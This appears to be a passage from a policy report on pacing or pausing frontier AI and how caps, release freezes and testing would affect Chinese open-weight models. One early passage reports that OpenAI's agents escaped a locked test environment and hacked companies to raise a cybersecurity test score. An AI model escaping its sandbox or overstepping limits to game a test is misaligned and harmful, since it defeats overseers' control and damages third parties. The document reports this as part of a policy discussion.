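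Most local adaptations would be far below that limit. A university could train Qwen 3.8 27B on about 62 billion tokens, roughly the text of several hundred thousand books, before it had to report the run, and on about 620 billion before the prohibition applied. A major upgrade to a larger model could exceed the limit. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would reach the post-training limit after about 160 billion tokens, so the extra reinforcement learning that turned it into K3.1 Pro might not have been legal.

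Article IV applies the limit to each run and does not explain how to count several runs on the same model. Ten successive runs of just under 10²² FLOP each would add up to almost 10²³ without an inspector seeing any of them. Developers already build on each other's derivatives, so this could happen without anyone intending to evade the rules.

Hardware rules would affect users of large models more than users of small ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. K3.1 Pro's weights would fill the memory of 18 H100s, so a company hosting the model on those chips would be monitored, though it might avoid this by using chips with more memory. Someone running a small Qwen model on a laptop would notice no change.

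Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, although those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the coalition banned that too. A government in the Global South that did not join could keep the weights it had downloaded but might struggle to replace or add to the machines that run them.

### Slowing the leading labs

Employees of the leading American companies have asked for something much less restrictive. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to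 slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter asked for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but not for an immediate slowdown.

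OpenAI evidently saw no conflict between pacing and open releases. It had just signed an industry letter defending open-weight models when it endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and it said in the endorsement that it hoped to help develop the tools alongside other labs and "the open-source community" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which would halt progress and resume it later, from pacing, which means choosing how fast to go. Leicht thinks a pause would be a mistake because development could resume in worse circumstances. But he complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

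Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed proposals from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Pacing is meant to give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, and Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training".

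In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

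Amodei also wants a government agency to be able to block a training run, which could stop a model before there was anything to release. In September he had suggested limiting the computation companies use to improve their models. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains that he now prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities, because they reward companies for improving safety. The day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as developers proved their safeguards worked, but they did not propose a way to enforce the limits.

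If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese ones could keep publishing models and would have a chance to catch up. Labs that distil American models might slow somewhat too, since they would have to wait longer for better models to copy. To prevent China from taking the lead, Amodei mainly wants to restrict its access to chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose.

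If Chinese companies accepted the same waiting period, they could still publish new models, because the wait applies to a developer's own use of a model in research. But if Moonshot published a model's weights on the first day, a lab outside the agreement could immediately use them to speed up its own research, which could defeat the purpose of the wait. The waiting period would therefore need to cover every capable lab or delay publication as well. A 60-to-90-day delay would postpone open releases but not stop them.

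### Testing before release

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation. Dozens of companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, responded with a joint letter that opposed restrictions on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter. It published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026).

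In that Anthropic statement, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it is also vulnerable to them.

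Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US government, had already described a possible testing system. The system would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities and hire an independent evaluator. One enforcement option in the framework is an agency that could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, order it to restrict access to a model already in use.

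The obligations on developers make no separate provision for open weights, but they would affect open and closed models differently. An order to restrict access would not reach downloaded copies. The proposed agency would also consider a model's active safeguards when judging its risk. On a closed service, these could include filters and account checks, which would not protect downloaded weights. The same model might therefore pass the agency's assessment if offered through an API but fail if released openly. Testing could thus stop the most capable open models, even though its supporters oppose a ban.

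The financial thresholds could also exempt important open developers. DeepSeek's February 2025 estimate of its API income is about $205 million a year, less than half the revenue threshold. The thresholds might still cover DeepSeek because of its spending, since it raised $7 billion in 2026. But a smaller start-up could publish a very capable model without being covered. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

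The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes combining stricter testing with a cap on training. It wants a treaty signed by all UN members and an international agency that approves large training runs and deployments. Developers could deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The proposal does not mention open weights, but publishing them would presumably count as deployment, so companies would need approval to release even models trained before the treaty.

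PauseAI would also forbid training general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless developers could guarantee their safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² weights, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. DeepSeek-V3 is below both numerical limits, while K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro exceed the limit on weights. The ability test is probably the strictest today, because much smaller models now match or beat the original GPT-4 on many tasks. PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and societies can keep them under democratic control.

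The effect of mandatory testing on Chinese releases would depend on the pass mark. K3.1 Pro still did well on a hacking test after Moonshot tried to limit its skills, so it would probably fail PauseAI's requirement that a model have no dangerous capabilities. It might pass under Anthropic's framework, where the question is whether the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

### A release freeze

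Neither MIRI's draft nor PauseAI's proposal includes an outright ban on publishing new weights, and Amodei rejects a ban on open models as a category. The closest Chinese proposal to such a ban is Huang Li's list of models that nobody may publish. US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models, which would reduce the models' audience without stopping their release. Amodei argued that this would do nothing about misuse, because criminals who misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

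A pause could apply only to the release of model weights. Moonshot could then train a successor to K3.1 Pro and sell access to it, but not publish its weights. Users could keep using and adapting older open models, which would gradually fall behind closed ones.

Negotiators would have to decide whether the freeze covered derivatives. Developers publish many Qwen derivatives every day, and most pose no new danger. But if derivatives were exempt, a company could rename an improved model and present it as a modification of an old one. As a compromise, negotiators could adapt the post-training limit in MIRI's draft and let people publish modifications that used little computation. They would also need a rule for private transfers, since a developer could give weights to a friendly government or hosting company without publishing them.

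A freeze on releases would have to be enforced differently from a cap on training. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors have a chance to find it before it finishes. A release is easy to see, but only once the weights are public and it is too late to prevent it. A freeze would therefore depend on penalties harsh enough to deter companies and on good protection against theft and leaks. Known companies like Alibaba would be easy to punish, but a single anonymous leak could do as much damage as an official release.

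People who fear superintelligence have little reason to support a freeze without a cap, because they think the danger begins when a company trains the model. A freeze also would not address Amodei's main concern, which is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. A freeze alone makes most sense to people who mainly worry about criminals and terrorists.

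In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), an American software engineer, proposes the opposite law as a way to slow AI down. It would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, but not those of internal models. Other companies could then host each new model more cheaply, which could reduce its developer's profit and weaken the incentive to build the next one. But Chinese companies already give away many of their best models and have continued to improve them quickly. Companies could also keep their strongest models internal and still use them to speed up AI research.

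### Whether a pause should cover open weights

Supporters of a pause have good reasons to want open releases covered. Amodei, who opposes a ban, agrees that developers cannot withdraw published weights and that it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. The kind of retraining that removed many of R1's political refusals could also target a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks or weapons.

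Modifying a model can also make it more capable, as Moonshot showed when it upgraded K3 to K3.1 Pro. K3's weights had been public since July, so another organisation could have attempted a similar upgrade, though it would have needed a lot of computing power and expertise, which most criminals lack but some governments have. Testing K3 before its release would not have measured the capabilities someone could add later.

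Scher and colleagues add that if a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training. That would be difficult even if only a few companies were running closed models, and practically impossible with weights on thousands of private machines. They also note that new ways of prompting an old model could greatly improve its results, so a model that passes its tests today might fail them a year later.

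The case for relying on testing is that most open models are not dangerous. They are free to use apart from the computing power to run them, increase competition and give customers more control. Amodei argues that tests should determine whether a particular open model adds to the risk, and that new training methods may make open models safer. But he disputes the industry letter's claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

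Much of the disagreement is about how far governments can trust the tests. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when models will become dangerous. If a test misses a danger in a closed model, the company can restrict access once someone finds it, but it cannot recall weights it has published. This justifies a stricter pass mark for publishing weights than for offering an API, at least near the frontier. It is a much weaker reason to stop the release of small models whose abilities are already widely available.

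Governments could also require companies to offer a model through an API for a period before releasing its weights. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before it released the weights. A wait of several months would give testers more time to study how people used a model while the company could still correct it or shut it down.

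## What China would lose, keep and gain

People who had already downloaded Chinese models could keep using them during a pause. If the pause stopped new releases, China's loss would depend on how quickly people gave up the old models and what they could replace them with.

### How long old models stay in use

If use of the existing models halves at regular intervals, the amount left is:

S(t) = S₀ × 2^(−t/h)

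S₀ is the amount of use when the pause begins, and S(t) is the amount t years later. The half-life, h, is the number of years use takes to fall by half. The half-lives in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13% | 2% | Almost none |
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 3 years | 79% | 63% | 31% |

No published study appears to have measured h for Chinese open models, but scientific papers provide some evidence. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and counted only papers whose authors had used the model in their research. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. Models from 2019 took about four years to peak, while those from 2023 took about a year and a half. Trišović defines a model's lifespan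 as the time its use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each later year of release.

A lifespan includes part of the rise in a model's use as well as the fall, so it is longer than the half-life in the formula, but the published curves allow a rough conversion. If each curve peaks at 100%, use drops to half about 2.9 years after the peak for models from 2019, 1.4 years for those from 2022 and one year for those from 2023. Half-lives of one and three years are therefore plausible for researchers. The 2023 estimate is weak because it uses only three years of data. The sample includes no Qwen or DeepSeek models and only a few closed ones, so it can't show whether open models last longer.

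Developers who rent models switch much faster. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) tracked how many new users of each model on OpenRouter came back in later months. Even the most loyal groups, early users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, had shrunk to about 40% of their original size by the fifth month. At that rate, a group halves in slightly under four months. DeepSeek never had a similarly loyal group, though some of its users left and returned after trying other models.

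OpenRouter makes switching between models unusually easy. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that seven in ten accounts there use models from at least two providers. The service handles only about 2% of the text that AI models process worldwide, so its figures are a poor guide to how long a bank or a ministry keeps a model.

Small models inside other software can last much longer. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face changed from one snapshot to the next, but models from 2022 were still among the most downloaded in 2026. Trišović also found that the ten models from before 2022 that had kept the most users were all general-purpose base models, which other developers adapt. This is encouraging for Qwen, the most common starting point for new derivatives.

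A single half-life therefore doesn't show how much users differ. Suppose half of all use comes from large rented models with a half-life of six months, and the other half from small embedded ones with a half-life of three years. After two years, 35% of the original use would remain, about nine-tenths of it from the small models. China would lose most of the use that brings it prestige and business for its cloud companies, while keeping much of the use that few people notice.

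### If nobody can train a better model

A training cap that applied to every country would remove the main reason to stop using an old model. Trišović suggests that use falls because newer models displace older ones, though the data do not prove this. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models on OpenRouter tended to lose share when their developers stopped improving them. If no company could train a better large model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would not lose customers to a stronger successor, and the half-life of large models could rise from months to years.

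China would enter a pause in a strong position, because K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models and has few large open rivals from other countries. A government that wanted to run a large model on its own machines in 2028 would have much the same options as in 2026, and most of them would be Chinese.

Old models would still lose some users, because they have no information about events after their training unless other software supplies it, and because the smaller models allowed under a cap would keep improving. But Chinese companies would probably make many of those smaller models too.

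A cap would also prevent American companies from spending their much larger budgets on larger training runs. They could still use their chips to serve more customers, and they would keep any stronger models they had trained but not released, unless the agreement covered those too. Chinese chipmakers would have years to tune their software to the same few models, instead of starting again with every new model.

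China might also gain some safety. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, suggests that Communist Party leaders worry more about an American lab losing control of a model than about a Chinese one doing so. They believe they can manage their own companies, while investors and competitors push American labs to hurry. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. This is an outsider's guess about what Chinese leaders think, but if it is right, they have a selfish reason to want American companies to slow down.

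Despite these gains, China would lose the attention that each model launch brings. It would also lose some leverage, because adopters who expect no new models have less reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. If Chinese companies were about to overtake American ones, a cap would also stop them from taking the lead.

### If closed services keep improving

A release freeze without a training cap would have nearly the opposite effect, because closed models would keep improving while the newest open ones stayed as they were. Developers who need the best coding model would be the first to switch to closed ones, but a ministry that uses Qwen to sort documents might not notice the difference for years.

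Low prices would probably not keep customers who needed more capable models. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This is a correlation across very different models, and some customers care much more about price than others. Still, it suggests that cheap models also need to be good enough. Chinese open models won their share of OpenRouter's traffic within about a year and could lose it just as fast.

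Chinese companies could sell their new models as closed services too, so China would not necessarily lose capability or revenue. It would lose customers who chose open weights because no foreign company or government could cut off their access. Those customers would have to accept an ageing model or depend on a foreign service, and a Chinese service would have no obvious advantage over an American one.

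China would do best if only American companies slowed down. The June order against Anthropic was a small example. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relayed a CNBC report that such limits could give Chinese companies a strategic advantage. By September, according to the Center for American Progress, the US government had limited the release of several American models and no Chinese ones.

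| What stops | Effect on Chinese models already in use | Effect on China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs everywhere | Users keep them longer | Keeps its lead in large open models, loses new launches |
| New open weights only | Large models lose users quickly, small ones slowly | Keeps capability and API sales, loses its appeal as an independent option |
| American frontier work only | Newer Chinese models replace them | Gains users and may take the lead in capability |

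### What could happen without a pause

The spread of Chinese models could also slow without any agreement, so today's level of use is a poor baseline for measuring what China would lose from a pause. Suppose a pause left China with 63% of its present use after two years. If that use would otherwise have doubled, China would have less than a third of what it could have had. If American restrictions would otherwise have cut it in half, China would have more use with the pause than without it.

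After Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, officials in Washington looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered the tougher step of putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

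More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July. Besides making the safety arguments that Amodei disputed, they wrote that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of released weights, but thought a ban was the wrong response. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for narrower laws against its misuse.

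The letter doesn't mention Chinese models, although several of the signatories depend on them. Fireworks AI, for example, sells access to them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists DoorDash and Perplexity, which also signed, among the American companies that use them. The signatories' commercial interest helps explain why a ban on Chinese models would meet resistance inside the United States, though it doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong.

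The White House then left open models out of its framework for testing frontier AI. Under the framework, which the government has not published, companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly bars interpreting it to restrict open models once they are public. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it relies on companies that want the American government's goodwill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

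Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had still not put the Chinese labs on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a less direct approach that combines bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because distillers had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning.

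American restrictions would have less effect abroad. The State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, and MacCarthy thinks Washington might try to organise a worldwide boycott like its campaign against Huawei's network equipment. He expects other countries to resist, because the June order showed that they could suddenly lose access to American models.

Limits on chips could do more damage, since they affect how many new models China can train. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Chinese companies have trained their frontier models largely on such hardware,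 so strict enforcement could slow the release of new models even without a pause.

The same rule adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies there may find it harder to run large models, including Chinese ones, on their own machines. That could push some of them toward Huawei's chips or Chinese cloud services.

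American companies could also compete by releasing more large open models, as the signatories of the July letter want. Adopters who distrust closed American services might be happy with open American weights. Chinese officials could not stop such releases, which would reduce China's influence without taking anything away from users.

### How Beijing answered calls to slow down

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, also called for keeping advanced chips from China. Chinese officials replied within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

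The commerce ministry described Amodei's AI slowdown plan as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) remarks that the ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy. Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. One, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

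In these reported replies, neither ministry objected that a slowdown would stop open releases. Open models came up only when Xiao Qian, a governance researcher at Tsinghua University, commented on Anthropic's motives by pointing out that the company competes with them. The officials' silence is only weak evidence that Beijing cares little about open releases, because Amodei had not proposed to stop them, but it does show that chips and containment were the more urgent complaints.

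An earlier Chinese critique treated open models mainly as an obstacle to enforcement. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have a way to slow or pause frontier development. In response, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups, university labs and open-source communities, and that companies could keep training in secret. The researchers also noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before making the proposal. They repeated an accusation by David Sacks, a former White House official, that the company wanted to suppress cheaper open-source rivals.

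Before the September talks with the United States, state broadcaster CCTV addressed model releases more directly. In a post that many observers read as a list of Chinese conditions, it asked whether Washington should investigate its own companies before asking China to "restrict model releases and disclose risks". It wanted independent auditors to check those companies, and it wanted both countries to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The post suggests that China could discuss limits on releases if the rules also applied to American companies, but it does not agree to any limits and is not a government offer.

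Other official statements suggest that Beijing takes the dangers seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador as saying in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In September 2026 the country's main standards committee for AI security warned that AI might develop faster than people could foresee or control. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, chose the most encouraging statements it could find, but none of them includes an offer to stop training or releasing models.

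### Bessent's claim and the talks with Washington

On 8 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. Some evidence supports his claim about China. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down, and Chinese companies have released stronger models since.

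But those companies were competing with American ones that had not paused either. Their behaviour shows that China won't stop alone, but it is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits that also applied to the United States. Neither government appears to have publicly offered the other specific terms, so each can give the other's expected refusal as a reason not to ask.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology.

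In November Bessent said that the United States and China would exchange methods of testing models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was for American labs to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

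None of these reported agreements limits training or open releases. The exchange of testing methods is the most relevant to open models, because governments would need common tests to agree on which weights were safe to publish. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Terms that could lower the cost

An exemption for small models would protect most of what people download from China. Negotiators could agree to approve training runs below a set size automatically, without the inspectors' veto in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers in poorer countries would continue to get improved models that they could afford to run, and Chinese models would remain the most common starting point for derivatives. Developers could use distillation to put dangerous abilities into models below the limit, so exempt models would still need occasional tests. The exemption would not protect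 larger models like K3.1 Pro, which bring China the most prestige.

Shared testing could still allow some large releases. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that approved auditors certify models that meet them. The same tests would apply to all models, including open Chinese ones. Certification might even help Chinese companies by reassuring foreign customers who now distrust them.

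Beijing would find MacCarthy's enforcement method harder to accept. American cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face would have to refuse any foreign open model that had not passed specific US safety tests. This would give Washington control over the main route by which Chinese models reach foreign users, and developers could respond by moving to China's ModelScope. Beijing would have less reason to object to tests that both governments designed and supervised.

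Guaranteed access for developing countries would address their fear of losing service. The guarantee would require American and Chinese companies to keep serving any country that obeyed the agreement, and would bar both governments from cutting off users by nationality, as Washington did in June. No government appears to have proposed this. It would matter most in a release freeze, when adopters could no longer download new weights, but they would have to rely on a promise instead of files they hold themselves. Approved hosts in several developing countries could hold the newest weights under supervision, which would make a cut-off harder, though each additional host would increase the risk of theft.

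The guarantee would help adopters more than it would help China. If American and Chinese companies gave the same guarantee, China would no longer stand out as the supplier that cannot take its models back. Beijing would gain goodwill only if people associated the guarantee with China.

WAICO could run training courses, help members choose and test models, or share out computing time during a pause. A visible role in an international agreement would give China some of the standing it now gets from new model releases.

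The United States would probably not let WAICO judge whether countries were obeying the agreement. Hajdari reports that China is staffing the organisation from its own ministries. The United States would more readily accept WAICO as one of several bodies that deliver benefits, alongside the UN or an American-led group.

Access to chips might matter more to Beijing than any of these terms. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for China is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts its access to frontier computing. An agreement could allow sales of chips for running approved models at monitored sites, which would help China serve customers without allowing larger training runs. Amodei and many in Congress want tighter limits instead, because they fear that China would use the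 chips to overtake the United States if the agreement collapsed.

### Open weights as a place to start

The researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that the safety of open-weight models is a practical place for the United States and China to start cooperating. Researchers in either country can download the other's models and test them without visiting a laboratory or trusting a company's report. Both governments also want open models to succeed. A disaster caused by one would probably turn the public against all of them, so each government has a reason to care about the other's safety standards.

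Loke and Casper suggest starting with a group of technical experts who would meet regularly and share their main concerns. The group could later develop common standards for high-risk open models and agree on capabilities that no released model should have. This would not require a treaty and would fit into the dialogue the two governments have since set up.

Such cooperation would be less useful for enforcing a training cap. Testing a published model shows some of what it can do, but not how much computation its developer used or what else the company has trained in private. To keep dangerous models out of circulation, developers would also have to give foreign testers access before release, which requires much more trust than downloading a public file.

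Loke and Casper themselves warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards against their rivals. A country could set a capability limit just above what its own open models can do and just below what its rival's can, or make testing so slow that foreign models are out of date by the time they pass. Chinese officials already suspect that American safety proposals are meant to contain China, and the US commerce secretary's remarks about CAISI's DeepSeek test gave them some reason to. American officials could have similar doubts about tests from Chinese regulators, who check models for political content as well as danger.

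Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests and pass marks before anyone knew which models would fail, and by having testers from both countries publish their results. They could begin with biological weapons, because a mistake would hurt both countries and neither gains commercially from a model that knows more about them. Cybersecurity would be harder, because a strict limit on hacking skills would also limit programming ability, and so hurt whichever country depended more on selling open models to software developers.
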